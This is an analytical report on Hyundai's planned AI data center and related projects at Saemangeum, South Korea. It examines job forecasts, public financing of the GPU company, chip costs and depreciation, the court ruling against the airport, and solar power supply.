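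"Complete" has a limited meaning here, because the plan reserves some areas to be developed only if companies ask for them, and 김양근 (2026), in *전북도, 새만금에 'K-푸드 수출허브단지' 만든다*, describes 2035 as the target for the first phase. The government had announced the 2050 target only six years earlier, in 2020, according to Asia Economy's *Prime Minister Chung*.

The transport plan schedules the first two berths of a new port for 2027, an international airport for 2030 and a railway for 2033. Builders finished the two berths this year. The full port is to have nine berths by 2040, at a cost of about 3.2 trillion won. The port still lacks land behind the quays where companies would store and handle goods, which limits the use of the berths. Private investors were supposed to prepare this land but made slow progress, and the governor has asked the state to take over the first 1.18 square kilometers for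 about 206 billion won. According to 김양근 (2026), in *새만금항 신항 배후부지, 국가 재정사업 전환 '밝은 빛'*, Park promised only to consider the request. The province wants the port ready before 2029 because Hyundai plans to start producing robots for export in 2030.

The government had already promised in 2021 to finish the airport by 2030, Cho reported in *Saemangeum to Become Energy Self-Sufficient City by 2024*.

### In force, proposed or only requested

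In July the Saemangeum agency changed the rules for the national industrial complex to suit Hyundai. It turned land reserved for support facilities into mixed-use land and set aside a site for equipment that will bring in power from floating solar panels, according to 서울신문's *새만금 국가산단 개발·실시계획 변경* (2026). *민주 메가성장특위 새만금 첫 방문* (김양근, 2026) reports that the data center also passed its architectural review on 16 October, two weeks before the Gunsan office opened. Most of the financial and tax support is less advanced.

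| Measure | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Land-use change in the industrial complex | In force since July 2026 |
| Architectural review of the data center | Passed on 16 October |
| Revised Master Plan | Approved on 28 October |
| First two port berths | Built; opening planned for 2027 |
| Airport by 2030 | In the plan, but courts have canceled the project's basic plan |
| Railway by 2033 | In the plan |
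| Regional investment subsidy | In the government's 2027 budget proposal |
| Special zones with tax relief | Province is seeking them |
| State funding for land behind the port | Under review |
| Housing, schools and health care for workers | Under discussion |

Jeonbuk wants the government to create two types of special zone at Saemangeum. One would support strategic industries that cross provincial borders. The other would exempt companies from some regulations so that they could test new products. This matters for robots and self-driving vehicles because existing rules often assume a human operator. The province describes the zones as a package that would include cuts in corporate tax and customs duties. On 29 October it asked visiting lawmakers for help with the law needed to create the cross-provincial zones. It also asked the state to pay a larger share of the cost of industrial land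 that companies rent.

The province is seeking a change in the law for Hyundai's smart city too, so that the state can help fund it. For the data center's electricity, the province is still negotiating with the government over designating an RE100 industrial complex.

### How to get 71,000 jobs from 8.9 trillion won

In October, 함 reported Hyundai's February forecast of 16 trillion won and 71,000 jobs as the government's own expectation. The government was repeating the company's numbers, so its agreement does not independently confirm them. Asia Economy wrote that the estimate is based on input-output tables from the Bank of Korea, the central bank, but did not say who did the calculation, so the forecast cannot be attributed to the bank.

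An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other industry. A forecaster starts with planned spending, such as construction. The table shows how much cement, steel and cable builders need for each won of work, then what the cement and steel makers need in turn, and so on through ever smaller rounds. If *f* is the original spending in each industry and *A* is the table of purchases per won of output, total output is *f* + *Af* + *A²f* + …, which equals (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*, where *I* is the identity matrix. The forecaster then multiplies each industry's output by its number of workers per billion won.

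A simplified version of the calculation gives Hyundai's total. If each won spent leads to 0.44 won of further purchases within Korea, and the same happens in every later round, one won produces 1 / (1 − 0.44), or about 1.8 won of output. At that rate, 8.9 trillion won produces about 16 trillion.

함 calls the 16 trillion won an effect on production. National income would rise by considerably less, because the table counts some value more than once. If a steel mill sells a robot maker one million won of steel and the robot sells for three million, the table counts four million won of output, although the robot's price already includes the steel.

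The direct jobs in the forecast include jobs at building firms as well as at the finished sites. Asia Economy described the 71,000 as direct and indirect jobs only, but Hyundai's statement also counted induced jobs, which depend on workers spending their wages. Including induced jobs gives a larger total for the same investment.

The forecast of 71,000 jobs from 8.9 trillion won works out to about 8 jobs per billion won, or one for every 125 million won. That is near the average that Korean tables give for the whole economy, so the total is not absurd. But Hyundai's spending is far from average, because the budget includes tens of thousands of Nvidia chips, and most of the money for imported chips would support jobs abroad. If, for illustration, 3 trillion won went on imported equipment, the remaining 5.9 trillion would have to create about 12 jobs per billion won to reach the same total.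 Neither Asia Economy nor 함 explains whether the forecaster subtracted imports.

A job in the tables normally means one year of work, and construction workers leave when a building is finished. Hyundai's investment is to run until 2035. If the 71,000 jobs are years of work spread evenly over ten years, they amount to about 7,100 people working at any one time across Korea.

### Who would still work there in 2035

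A large data center usually has a permanent staff of several dozen to a few hundred, mainly technicians, electricians, cooling engineers and guards. Asia Economy and 송 give no staff figure for Saemangeum in their accounts of Hyundai's announcements. Since the data center takes 65 percent of the budget, its proportional share of the forecast would be about 46,000 jobs. A permanent staff of 300 would be less than 1 percent of that. The budget ministry describes the center as a 100-megawatt facility, so a staff near the top of the usual range would be a high estimate.

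The robot factory would probably employ more people per won invested, but it and its suppliers' zone receive only 0.4 trillion won, less than 5% of the total. Most of the spending goes to the part of the plan that creates the fewest lasting jobs.

The Jeonbuk Institute raised a similar concern in June, although it supports the investment. Its researchers Lee Ji-seon and Kim Si-baek compared two places that had attracted advanced industry. Hsinchu in Taiwan has chip factories, research laboratories and housing close together. People aged 20 to 34 make up 18.5 percent of its population, compared with 18.2 percent in Taiwan as a whole. Loudoun County in Virginia has one of the world's largest groups of data centers, and its share is 15.9 percent, compared with 20.1 percent in the United States as a whole. The researchers attributed Loudoun's low share to the small number of jobs in automated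 data centers and to expensive housing and noise.

Two places are limited evidence. Hsinchu's lead is only 0.3 percentage points, and Loudoun is a wealthy suburb that many young adults could not afford even without its data centers. More useful is the institute's analysis of Korea's 17 provinces and large cities, which found that youth employment, housing supply and parks explained where young people moved, while a concentration of high-tech industry by itself did not. Jeonbuk ranks fifth in Korea for housing supply and third for parks, so its main weakness is jobs. Access to daily services is also a problem near Saemangeum, because most are in established cities such as Jeonju and Iksan.

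Members of Jeonbuk's provincial council have pressed the authorities on the same point. Seo Nan-i, who chairs the council's committee on the government's large projects, said in September that the Master Plan must bring results that residents and local firms can feel (김재복, 2026, *전북특별자치도의회, 새만금 기본계획 변경안 대응 간담회 개최*).

The province has responded by trying to make it easier for workers to settle. On 3 November it formed a council with Hyundai, the Saemangeum agency and Gunsan to discuss housing, schools, health care, transport and culture. The members considered using existing homes near the site, running more commuter buses and improving care for children and women giving birth. Jeonbuk National University may also set up a course tailored to Hyundai's hiring needs. *전북도, 현대차 새만금 투자 맞춤형 '정주여건 개선' 추진* (김양근, 2026) describes all these measures as under review or negotiation. Better housing would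 help keep workers in Jeonbuk but would not increase the number of people a data center needs.

In 2026, Hyundai Motor's union opposed putting humanoid robots into the company's factories without the union's agreement. That dispute concerns existing car plants, and neither Asia Economy nor 함 reports that the union has challenged the Saemangeum forecast. The union could reasonably challenge it, because the method adds up the work created by Hyundai's spending without subtracting jobs lost elsewhere. A factory making 30,000 robots a year might employ people in Gunsan but produce robots that replace workers in Ulsan.

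### What the public would pay

The government's 2027 budget proposal includes a new 700-billion-won fund for large investments outside the Seoul region. The fund can cover up to half of a company's spending on facilities. A local government has to grant a subsidy first, and the national government then adds two to five times as much. 함 reports that the government plans to use the fund for Hyundai, among other companies.

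The maximum subsidy for the entire data center, half of its 5.8 trillion won, would be 2.9 trillion won. That is more than four times the whole fund, so Hyundai cannot receive it from one year's budget, and other companies will want money from the fund too. But even 300 billion won would be a lot for a center with 300 permanent jobs, or one billion won per job. The government could answer that the center may attract other employers and that the subsidy comes with a much larger private investment. That answer is convincing only if Hyundai would otherwise have built a smaller center or chosen a location the government considers less useful.

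The same proposal also includes 120 billion won for the airport, 71.7 billion for the port and 56 billion for its rail link. These projects predate Hyundai's plan and are meant to serve other users, so it would be wrong to count their full cost against the data center or to credit Hyundai's investment alone with the growth they are supposed to bring.

Objections to the public cost of Saemangeum intensified in 2023 after the World Scout Jamboree, an international youth camp held there that August, failed badly. The government of the time cut the next year's Saemangeum construction budget by 78 percent and ordered a review of every project, including the airport and railway, according to Daum's *Korean gov’t cuts Saemangeum budget by 78% after Jamboree failure*. An editorial, Daum's *A big picture is needed for Saemangeum project (KOR)*, welcomed the review after 32 years of "enormous" spending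 on expanding the country's land. The Democratic Party, then in opposition, and politicians from Honam condemned the decision.

That criticism came before Hyundai's plan, which partly answers it because at least one large company now wants to use the new land. But the episode also showed how quickly a new government can reverse a commitment to Saemangeum, and the 2035 target falls after President Lee's term ends.

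### Birds, tidal flats and water

On 18 November, three weeks after the committee approved the Master Plan, the Seoul High Court upheld a 2025 ruling that canceled the basic plan for Saemangeum's airport. Campaigners against the airport had sued the land ministry. The judges found that the ministry had not properly considered the danger of birds hitting aircraft when it chose the site, according to 최용락's *새만금 공항 건설, 항소심도 취소 결론* (2026). In a model used to compare locations, the risk at Saemangeum was much higher than at other Korean airports, but the ministry had called the danger small, relying mainly on experience at the neighboring Gunsan airport.

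The ministry and the province argued that the bird risk was manageable and the airport necessary, according to 서울신문's *오는 10월 14일, 새만금국제공항 건설 운명의 날* (2026). The court accepted that regional development is a public benefit, but reasoned that an airport can provide that benefit only if aircraft can use it safely. It also expected the project to reduce bird numbers and damage habitat on the nearby Seocheon tidal flat. After the ruling, the ministry said it respected the decision and would study the text before deciding what to do next. It has until 9 December to appeal to the Supreme Court.

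The People's Health Institute, a progressive research group, welcomed the ruling in *새만금공항 취소 판결, '새와 사람이 함께 이룬 승리'를 지키려면* (2026). It pointed out that the ministry's own assessment gave the airport a benefit-cost ratio of 0.479, so each won spent would return less than half a won in benefits. State auditors expected the airport to lose 20 billion won a year. At Muan, the nearest comparable airport, passenger numbers reached only 9 percent of the forecast.

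The institute also objects to the reclamation itself. It criticizes the Saemangeum agency for planning to fill in ecologically valuable salt marsh and to dredge the lake behind the sea wall, which critics say will worsen the lake's water quality. The wall limits the exchange of water with the sea, so nutrients that rivers carry in from farms and towns can build up and feed algae. As the algae decay, they use up oxygen that fish and shellfish need. Environmental groups want more seawater let in, fisheries restored and the surviving Sura tidal flat protected as a wetland.

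김양근 reports that the revised plan is to include more sluice gates and a tidal power station, which the province presents as protection against floods and pollution. Letting more seawater through the wall could partly meet the environmental groups' demand. Tripling the industrial land works against that demand, because the new land needs fill material and the new factories will produce wastewater.

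These objections apply to the data center only indirectly. The institute's commentary does not mention Hyundai. Hyundai's plot is in a part of the industrial complex where workers are already preparing the ground, so stopping the data center would not bring back a tidal flat there. The data center's main ecological effect may come through the Master Plan, since officials used Hyundai's needs to justify a faster timetable for everyone. Some of the land for Hyundai's solar panels will come from existing farmland, according to 김한식. Using that land should do less harm than filling in more of the lake.

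A data center can operate without an airport next to it, so Hyundai could build at Saemangeum even if the ruling stands. Losing the airport would matter more to the province, which has promised companies a combination of port, railway and airport. The People's Health Institute acknowledges that many residents want the airport because they fear Jeonbuk will otherwise get nothing, and says the airport's opponents must explain how people there would make a living. It proposes marine tourism and fishing but does not estimate how many jobs they would create.

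## Who pays, and which chips will be installed

Besides paying for land and transport at Saemangeum, the South Korean state will own part of the company that buys Hyundai's AI chips. On 26 November 2026, the committee that manages the National Growth Fund, a government program for advanced industries, approved a package of 2.2041 trillion won for about 20,000 GPUs. HMG AI Factory, one of the two special-purpose companies Hyundai promised in October, will buy the chips and rent them to Hyundai Motor, Kia and other members of the group, according to *국민성장펀드, 현대차·대한항공 첨단사업 지원⋯총 4.3조 승인* (도, 2026).

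This was the first large sum for the data center with an approved source. Hyundai's affiliates will put up about a tenth of it, and the state and private lenders will provide the rest. Another 3.6 trillion won of the data center's 5.8-trillion-won budget still has no announced source.

### A landlord and a tenant

HMG AI Factory will presumably rent space in the data center from the SPC that is to build it, although neither 송 nor 도 describes a lease. Hyundai Motor and Kia would then pay for computing from HMG AI Factory, which would use that income to pay its lenders and the SPC.

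Having two companies also makes financial sense, besides the speed and expertise that Hyundai mentions. A data center building can last 30 years or more, while large owners usually write off AI chips over five or six years. A bank can make a long loan on a building because it can take over the property and look for another tenant if the borrower defaults. A bank that lends on chips needs its money back before the chips lose most of their value. If one company owned both, each bank would have to worry about the other's claims.

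The two companies also face different risks, so investors can choose the risk they understand. A late permit or an expensive foundation would hurt the data center SPC, while idle chips or a fall in the price of computing would hurt HMG AI Factory, the GPU company. Hyundai AutoEver, which runs the group's IT systems, is investing in HMG AI Factory. Hyundai Engineering & Construction would fit better in the data center SPC, but Hyundai's October announcement did not assign the other four affiliates to either company.

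The separation only partly protects the lenders. If HMG AI Factory could not pay its rent, the data center SPC would lose what is probably its main tenant, in a place with few other tenants. Both companies ultimately depend on how much computing Hyundai Motor and Kia want to buy.

도 describes HMG AI Factory as a company that Hyundai has already set up, so Hyundai appears to have founded it in November as promised. The report does not mention the data center SPC, which Hyundai had planned to found the same month. It is unclear whether Hyundai had done so by early December.

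### What Hyundai AutoEver's filing showed

Hyundai AutoEver disclosed the first specific figures in an investor filing on 30 October. It will pay 114.608 billion won for 1,146,080 shares in HMG AI Factory, a 26 percent stake (남, 2026, *현대오토에버, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 1146억원 투자…GPUaaS 사업 진출*). The sum equals 6.1 percent of AutoEver's equity at the end of 2025, so AutoEver could survive losing the entire investment. It will pay in six installments between 2026 and the end of 2031, though both the schedule and the final stake may change.

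Based on the filing, the company's total equity is about 441 billion won (114.608 billion divided by 0.26) if every shareholder pays the same price per share. That is 7.6 percent of the data center's budget.

The 441 billion won was only equity, the money that owners put into a company, and companies that buy expensive equipment usually borrow much more. The gap of more than 90 percent between that amount and the 5.8 trillion won was therefore not necessarily a funding shortfall. As of October, Hyundai had also not published how it would divide the 5.8 trillion won between the two SPCs, so outsiders could not tell what total to compare the 441 billion with. The filing did not show whether Hyundai had secured the rest of the money.

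The November approval confirmed the estimate, with total equity of 440.8 billion won, and added the loans. 도 gives one figure for all the Hyundai affiliates together, so the second line of this table is that figure minus AutoEver's share.

| Source of money for HMG AI Factory | Equity (billion won) | Loans (billion won) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai AutoEver | 114.6 | – | 5% |
| Other Hyundai affiliates | 110.2 | – | 5% |
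| State fund | 216.0 | 1,000.0 | 55% |
| Private lenders | – | 763.3 | 35% |
| Total | 440.8 | 1,763.3 | 100% |

The state's money comes from the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund, the public part of the National Growth Fund. The Advanced Strategic Industries Fund will hold 49 percent of the shares and Hyundai's affiliates 51 percent, a split that seems intended to leave Hyundai in control. But Korean company law requires two thirds of the votes for major changes, such as a merger or new articles of association. If the state's shares carry ordinary voting rights, the fund could block such changes.

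Neither 남 nor 도 gives the amounts for Hyundai Motor, Kia, Hyundai Mobis or Hyundai Engineering & Construction, or mentions filings by them. The most likely explanation is that the sums are too small to require disclosure. A listed Korean company has to disclose an investment in another company when the sum is large relative to its own equity, and 110 billion won is a tiny fraction of Hyundai Motor's equity.

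The group's affiliates do file disclosures for larger investments. In April, Hyundai Motor, Kia, Hyundai Mobis and two other affiliates disclosed on the same day that they were buying shares in HMG Future Complex, a company that will develop a research hub in Seoul. According to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Motor Group to Invest KRW 8 Trillion*, Hyundai Motor's investment was 2.89 trillion won, Kia's 2.36 trillion and Mobis's 1.10 trillion. These three investments total 28 times what all the affiliates are putting into HMG AI Factory.

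### How much of the risk is public

The fund's headline figure of 2.2 trillion won overstates its contribution because it includes 225 billion from Hyundai's affiliates and 763 billion from private lenders. The remaining 1.216 trillion is public money, which is still more than five times what the affiliates are investing.

If the company did badly, its shareholders would lose their money before its lenders did. If it failed before repaying anything and its chips and other property sold for 1 trillion won, the lenders would recover about 57 percent of their loans, assuming they all had equal claims. The state would then lose about 650 billion won, made up of 216 billion in equity and 433 billion in loans. Hyundai's affiliates would lose 225 billion.

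Such a failure is unlikely if Hyundai Motor and Kia sign long contracts to rent the chips. The company's income would then depend on two large carmakers with good credit, and the state would in effect be lending to them. If the carmakers can rent as little as they like, the public will carry much of the risk that Hyundai needs fewer GPUs than it expected. The province's account mentions no rental contract, parent-company guarantee, interest rate or repayment date, so outsiders cannot tell whether the state's loan is safe or speculative.

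Hyundai may end up paying more than the 10 percent in these figures. If the business works, rent from Hyundai Motor and Kia will repay the loans with interest and may earn the state a profit on its shares. The public money mainly lowers the cost of borrowing and spreads the possible losses.

Hyundai could probably have managed without it. In April, people in the financial sector thought the group would struggle to fund all 9 trillion won of the Saemangeum plan itself, according to Asia Business Daily's *With Regional, Hydrogen, and Robotics Advantages, Why Hyundai's Saemangeum Is Emerging*. They pointed to the size of the data center and the trillions of won needed for the solar and hydrogen plants. But that same month, three affiliates committed 6.35 trillion won to the Seoul research hub, more than the data center's entire budget.

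The loans are defensible. Hyundai can't spend the money it has promised to the Seoul project on Saemangeum, and land in Seoul keeps its value far better than chips do. The government also wants companies to invest in places they wouldn't choose for commercial reasons, and cheap credit is one way to persuade them. Each percentage point below the market rate would save HMG AI Factory 10 billion won a year on a state loan of 1 trillion won.

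### From a memorandum to an approval

Arranging the public financing took about eight months. In early April, the authorities were considering low-interest loans from the National Growth Fund, and six public financial institutions had formed a group to speed up support for Saemangeum. Asia Business Daily named the Korea Development Bank, the Industrial Bank of Korea, the Export-Import Bank of Korea and the Korea Credit Guarantee Fund among those expected to sign the memorandum with Hyundai. Hyundai reportedly planned to ask for help with the data center first.

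Commercial banks were also interested. The government was pressing them to lend more outside Seoul, but they had trouble finding large projects there that were worth the risk. An executive at one bank said Hyundai's arrival would bring its suppliers to Saemangeum faster, and that lending there could help the region with little danger of bad loans. This is the closest thing to an investor's opinion in the April coverage. It is based on Hyundai's reputation as a borrower, and the banker did not comment on the economics of renting out GPUs.

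On 1 July the Financial Services Commission, South Korea's financial regulator, announced about 16 trillion won in funding for the year across six fields related to physical AI. 이데일리's *금융위, 피지컬 AI 등에 16조 지원…"국민성장펀드 마중물"* (2026) lists the fields as AI, robots, future cars, defense, semiconductors and batteries. Hyundai's plan fits at least three of them.

The Saemangeum package was the largest of the five that the fund's committee approved on 26 November. Korean Air came second with 1.1 trillion won, all in loans, while Hyundai's company received both loans and a direct investment. The five approvals brought the fund's total to 28.3 trillion won, against a target of 30 trillion for the year. Hyundai's package accounts for 7 percent of that target. The officials therefore had a reason to favor large projects that were ready by the end of November, though this does not show that they judged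 Hyundai's project badly.

Approval also does not mean immediate payment. The Korea Development Bank raises money for the Advanced Strategic Industries Fund by selling bonds. In August it expected to sell up to 18 trillion won of them in 2027 and had applied for a state guarantee, according to 류 (2026), in *국민성장펀드, 내년 13.5조 집행…첨단산업 투자 본궤도*. With a guarantee, taxpayers would have to repay the bondholders if the fund could not. The fund would need 13.5 trillion won in 2027 for projects approved in 2026 and 2027.

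By early December, Hyundai AutoEver's board had approved its investment, and the fund had approved the money for the first 20,000 GPUs. For everything else, the April memorandum with the Korea Development Bank and other public lenders was still a statement of intent. 도 and 송 do not report any loan for the building. The regional investment subsidy that Hyundai might receive was still part of a budget proposal.

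### Are they the same 50,000 GPUs?

Hyundai's target of 50,000 GPUs is older than its plan for Saemangeum. On 31 October 2025, Hyundai and Nvidia announced that they would build an "AI factory", Nvidia's term for a data center that trains and runs AI models. Hyundai Motor Group (2025) said the companies aimed to train, check and deploy AI using 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Hyundai, Nvidia and South Korea's science ministry signed a memorandum the same day.

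This is weaker than a supply agreement. The announcement contains no order, price or delivery date, and it does not mention Saemangeum. The word "aim" also leaves both companies free to change the number.

The announcement also included a pledge to invest about $3 billion in physical AI in Korea, but did not specify how much each party would pay. The money was to cover data centers, a Hyundai center for applying physical AI and an Nvidia technology center. Bloomberg Government's *Hyundai, Nvidia to Build AI Factory for Mobility Solutions* (2025) repeated the $3 billion and the 50,000 chips but gave no further breakdown. Nvidia's main role in such a project is to sell the chips, so the $3 billion should not be read as a payment from Nvidia to Hyundai.

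Four months later, Hyundai announced up to 50,000 GPUs for Saemangeum. These are very probably the same chips it had already planned, now with a location, because the number and purpose are the same and Hyundai has never mentioned buying a total of 100,000. *South Korea Approves $1.65 Billion for Hyundai to Buy 20,000 GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) also treats the new purchase as a first step towards the 50,000.

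The $3 billion and the 5.8 trillion won overlap but cannot be identical. At the exchange rate Faisal uses, about 1,336 won to the dollar, $3 billion is 4 trillion won. That is 1.8 trillion less than Hyundai's budget for the Saemangeum data center, even though the $3 billion was also supposed to pay for two other centers. Hyundai may have raised its estimate once it had to include the building. Adding the two sums together would count most of the chips twice.

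Nvidia promised to support the project in June 2026. Jensen Huang said that Chung had told him about the project, compared it to Silicon Valley and argued that Korea needed an AI factory if it was going to make robots. 양 reported that Huang was willing to take part, but gave no quantity, price or delivery date. Huang had an interest in praising a customer's plan to buy Nvidia's chips.

| Date | GPUs | Money | Status |
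|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50,000 Blackwell | About $3 billion, including other centers | Shared aim and memorandum |
| February 2026 | Up to 50,000 | 5.8 trillion won, including the building | Memorandum |
| June 2026 | No number | No sum | Huang's spoken promise |
| November 2026 | About 20,000 | 2.2 trillion won | Approved financing |

Jin Eun-sook said in August that Hyundai was getting enough GPUs through Nvidia. Jin may have meant chips the group already used, or a place in Nvidia's queue. At the time, the company that is to buy the chips for Saemangeum did not exist, and its loans were three months away.

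Faisal reported that Hyundai has not named the chip model for its first purchase, and no order date has been published. If the 20,000 chips are Blackwells, they could do about as much training work as 40,000 of the older H100s, or about 60 percent of what Tesla's Texas cluster could do in mid-2025.

### What each GPU costs

The data center's 5.8 trillion won comes to 116 million won per GPU for 50,000 GPUs, including the building. The November package comes to 110 million won, or about $82,500, per GPU for the first 20,000.

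A server with eight Blackwell chips cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025, or a little over $60,000 per chip. A working cluster also needs storage and very fast networking so that thousands of chips can work on the same AI model. These can add a quarter or more to the price. The November figure is therefore plausible for complete Blackwell systems, but large buyers negotiate in private and newer chips usually cost more, so the price alone isn't enough to tell which chip Hyundai will buy.

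The comparison between the two Hyundai figures is more worrying for the plan. At 110 million won each, 50,000 GPUs would use up 5.5 trillion of the 5.8 trillion won, leaving only 0.3 trillion for the building, cooling and electrical equipment. As a rough rule, those cost at least $10 million per megawatt, so the budget ministry's figure of 100 megawatts would mean at least 1.3 trillion won.

After the first purchase, 3.6 trillion won of the budget remains. The building takes 1.3 trillion of that, which leaves about 75 million won for each of the other 30,000 GPUs, roughly a third less than for each GPU in the first batch. To make up the difference, Hyundai could buy older models at a discount, raise the budget or buy fewer chips, which its promise of "up to" 50,000 allows. Part of the 2.2 trillion won for the first batch might also cover interest and running costs, in which case the chips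 themselves cost less than that.

Hyundai's budget seemed small beside that of GS's campus at Donghae because the comparison divided it by the capacity of the whole 500-megawatt site. Divided by the 100 megawatts that the budget ministry expects, 5.8 trillion won is 58 trillion per gigawatt, slightly above GS's planned rate. Hyundai's budget is normal for a 100-megawatt data center full of chips. Hyundai would need about 29 trillion won to fill the whole site at that rate.

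### Chips from 2025 in a building from 2030

Faisal doubts that it makes economic sense to buy chips with borrowed money when a new generation comes out about once a year. Loans make up 80 percent of the November package. In March 2025, Nvidia announced that it would follow Blackwell with the Rubin generation in 2026, an improved Rubin in 2027 and a further generation, Feynman, in 2028. A Blackwell chip would be at least two generations old when the Saemangeum center opens in early 2030.

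An old chip loses value, even if it runs as fast as it did when new, because customers can get the same work done more cheaply on a newer one. HMG AI Factory will owe about 88 million won for each GPU. As an illustration, if a 110-million-won GPU can be resold for half its price after two years, it will then be worth 55 million won. If the company repays its loans in equal installments over five years, it will owe 53 million won per chip at that point, slightly less than the resale value. If it repays them over ten years, it will still owe 70 million won per chip, and selling the chips would not clear the debt.

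The useful life of a chip also determines the minimum price of an hour of computing. A GPU that is busy 80 percent of the time for five years has to earn about 3,100 won per busy hour to recover its purchase price. If Hyundai replaces it after three years, the figure rises to about 5,200 won. These figures exclude interest, electricity, staff and rent.

Old chips are a particular problem on a site with limited power. If a chip made in 2030 does four times as much training per kilowatt as a Blackwell, replacing a rack of Blackwells would quadruple the training Hyundai could do with the same electricity. Hyundai could move its old chips to less demanding tasks, such as running simulations or trained models, but they would still need power and cooling.

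HMG AI Factory plans to offer its GPU service from other sites until the data center is complete, 남 reported. Chips bought in 2027 could then run for three years before Saemangeum opens. Engineers could also use them to train the first version of Atria, which is due to go on sale before the center opens.

Hyundai can also buy in phases. AutoEver's six installments suggest that Hyundai intends to, because buying all the chips at once would require the shareholders' money sooner. If the other shareholders paid on the same schedule, and each installment, together with its share of the loans, bought the same number of chips, HMG AI Factory would add about 3,300 GPUs at a time. The last ones would arrive in 2031 and could be several generations newer than the first. The lenders may, however, provide their money earlier than the shareholders.

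To use other sites, HMG AI Factory would have to rent space with enough power and suitable cooling, and moving thousands of GPUs to Saemangeum later would interrupt the service. By 2030 it might make more sense to leave the old chips where they are and fill the new building with new ones. Some or all of the first 20,000 GPUs might then never run at Saemangeum, although the fund approved them as part of the project there. Neither 남 nor Faisal names the temporary sites. If they are near Seoul, the first public money for Hyundai's computing will do little for Jeonbuk.

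As of October, Hyundai had not disclosed how many GPUs the new company would buy, how the early service would work or how much of the computing would go to outside customers. Of these details, the November approval gave only the number of GPUs in the first purchase. 남 described a service for companies that do not want to buy their own GPUs, while 도 mentions only Hyundai's affiliates as customers.

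The share of outside customers matters because they can leave. A cloud customer will pay less for a three-year-old chip or rent a newer one elsewhere, so HMG AI Factory would have to cut its prices as its chips aged. Hyundai Motor and Kia could instead agree to pay a fixed price for years, which would protect the lenders and the state. But both companies are listed, so if that price turned out to be well above the market, their outside shareholders would bear the extra cost.

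## Whether Saemangeum can supply the electricity

HMG AI Factory can earn money from its chips only while they have power, and Hyundai wants to train its driving software around the clock. Saemangeum's main attraction for the group is its sunlight. How well solar power can meet this need depends on how much electricity the data center will use, and estimates based on Hyundai's figures can differ fivefold.

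### One hundred megawatts or five hundred

Nvidia sells Blackwell chips in racks of 72 GPUs, and each rack draws about 120 kilowatts. Hyundai would need nearly 700 racks for 50,000 GPUs, and together they would draw 83 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses add about a fifth, for a total of 100 megawatts, which matches the budget ministry's figure. The first 20,000 GPUs would need about 40 megawatts.

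Newer chips could raise the total, because each generation tends to draw more power. If each of the other 30,000 GPUs drew twice as much as a Blackwell, the center would need 160 megawatts. But data centers seldom run at their maximum all year. Park Wooyoung of the state-funded Korea Energy Economics Institute expects Korea's planned AI data centers to add 18.4 gigawatts of demand and use 121 terawatt-hours a year, according to Asia Business Daily's *Power Demand Surges by 38GW for AI and Semiconductors*. That works out to an average of about 75 percent of the maximum.

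All these estimates are far below the 500-megawatt site that Jin Eun-sook described in August. 500 megawatts would run 250,000 Blackwells at two kilowatts each. Jin did not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that Hyundai wants room to expand, and 김양근 reports that the province hopes for a second phase of Hyundai investment at Saemangeum. The 500 megawatts could also include other users of power on or near the site. The data center and the 200-megawatt electrolyzer would together need 300 megawatts, and the robot factory would add more.

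Even the smaller figure, 100 megawatts, is large for Korea. According to 비즈한국's *Attracting Big Tech AI Data Centers That ‘Devour Water and Electricity’*, the country's data centers have a combined capacity of barely 2 gigawatts, and the one widely considered the largest, which the internet company Naver runs in Sejong, now has 47 megawatts. Hyundai's center would have about twice the capacity of Naver's.

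The choice between 100 and 500 megawatts also affects the power line. The Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), the state-controlled company that runs the grid, normally connects a 100-megawatt customer at 154 kilovolts. A customer that needs more than 400 megawatts has to connect at 345 kilovolts, which requires bigger pylons and a bigger substation. Hyundai could start with the smaller connection, but would have to repeat much of the connection process when it expanded.

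### The solar plants Hyundai has and those it wants

Hyundai plans to supply the electricity by building solar plants, starting from an existing 99-megawatt plant. This is probably the one that Hyundai Engineering, a builder in the group, completed in December 2021 with the state-owned generator Korea South-East Power, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai Engineering Acquires Solar Power Plant Project Rights in Hillsboro, USA*. After five years of operation, the plant presumably has buyers for its electricity, so using it for the data center would take power from them.

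The next step is the 200-megawatt plant, for which Hyundai set up a company in September. 최 says the company is meant to supply energy to the Saemangeum AI Valley on a large scale. But in August 김한식 described a narrower use, with the solar panels on former farmland supplying the hydrogen plants. The data center will be elsewhere, in the industrial complex.

Neither reporter says whether the new company's plant will be on that farmland. The sizes suggest a connection, since a 200-megawatt solar plant would suit a 200-megawatt electrolyzer. If 김한식's account applies to this plant, the solar company founded in September will not supply the data center with any electricity.

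Hyundai has announced "gigawatt scale" solar power for 2035. In November 김양근 reported that Jeonbuk province would support 1.8 gigawatts of renewable energy projects that Hyundai is pursuing, so the figure does not cover everything at Saemangeum. 김양근 does not list the plants, their locations or their opening dates. The total presumably includes the announced gigawatt of solar power, of which the 200-megawatt plant is part. The other 800 megawatts could be more solar panels or a share in offshore wind farms, which the province also wants to support.

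A 400-megawatt solar plant under construction at Haenam, further south, will cover 4.79 square kilometers of salty reclaimed land and cost 680.7 billion won, according to Asia Business Daily's *400MW Solar Power Plant Breaks Ground in Haenam... To Supply SK hynix*. At the same density, Hyundai's 200-megawatt plant would need 2.4 square kilometers. If all 1.8 gigawatts were solar, they would cover about 22 square kilometers, 19 times the site Hyundai has announced.

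At Haenam's prices, Hyundai's solar budget of 1.3 trillion won would buy about 760 megawatts. That is close enough to make a gigawatt credible, especially if panels get cheaper. But 1.8 gigawatts would cost about 3 trillion won, so Hyundai would have to find partners or spend more than it has announced.

### From capacity to average output

A solar plant's capacity is the power it produces in full sun. Its capacity factor is its average output as a share of that maximum. Solar plants in Korea have a capacity factor of about 15 percent because of nights, clouds and the low winter sun. This is consistent with Park Wooyoung's forecast that 100 gigawatts of solar and wind power nationwide will generate about 150 terawatt-hours a year. That implies a capacity factor of 17 percent, which is higher because wind turbines raise the average.

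At a 15 percent capacity factor, a 200-megawatt solar plant produces 30 megawatts on average, or 263 gigawatt-hours a year. A data center drawing a constant 100 megawatts would use 876 gigawatt-hours a year.

| Solar capacity (MW) | Average output (MW) | Share of a 100 MW load over a year | Share of a 500 MW load over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 15 | 15% | 3% |
| 200 | 30 | 30% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 150 | 150% | 30% |
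| 1,800 | 270 | 270% | 54% |

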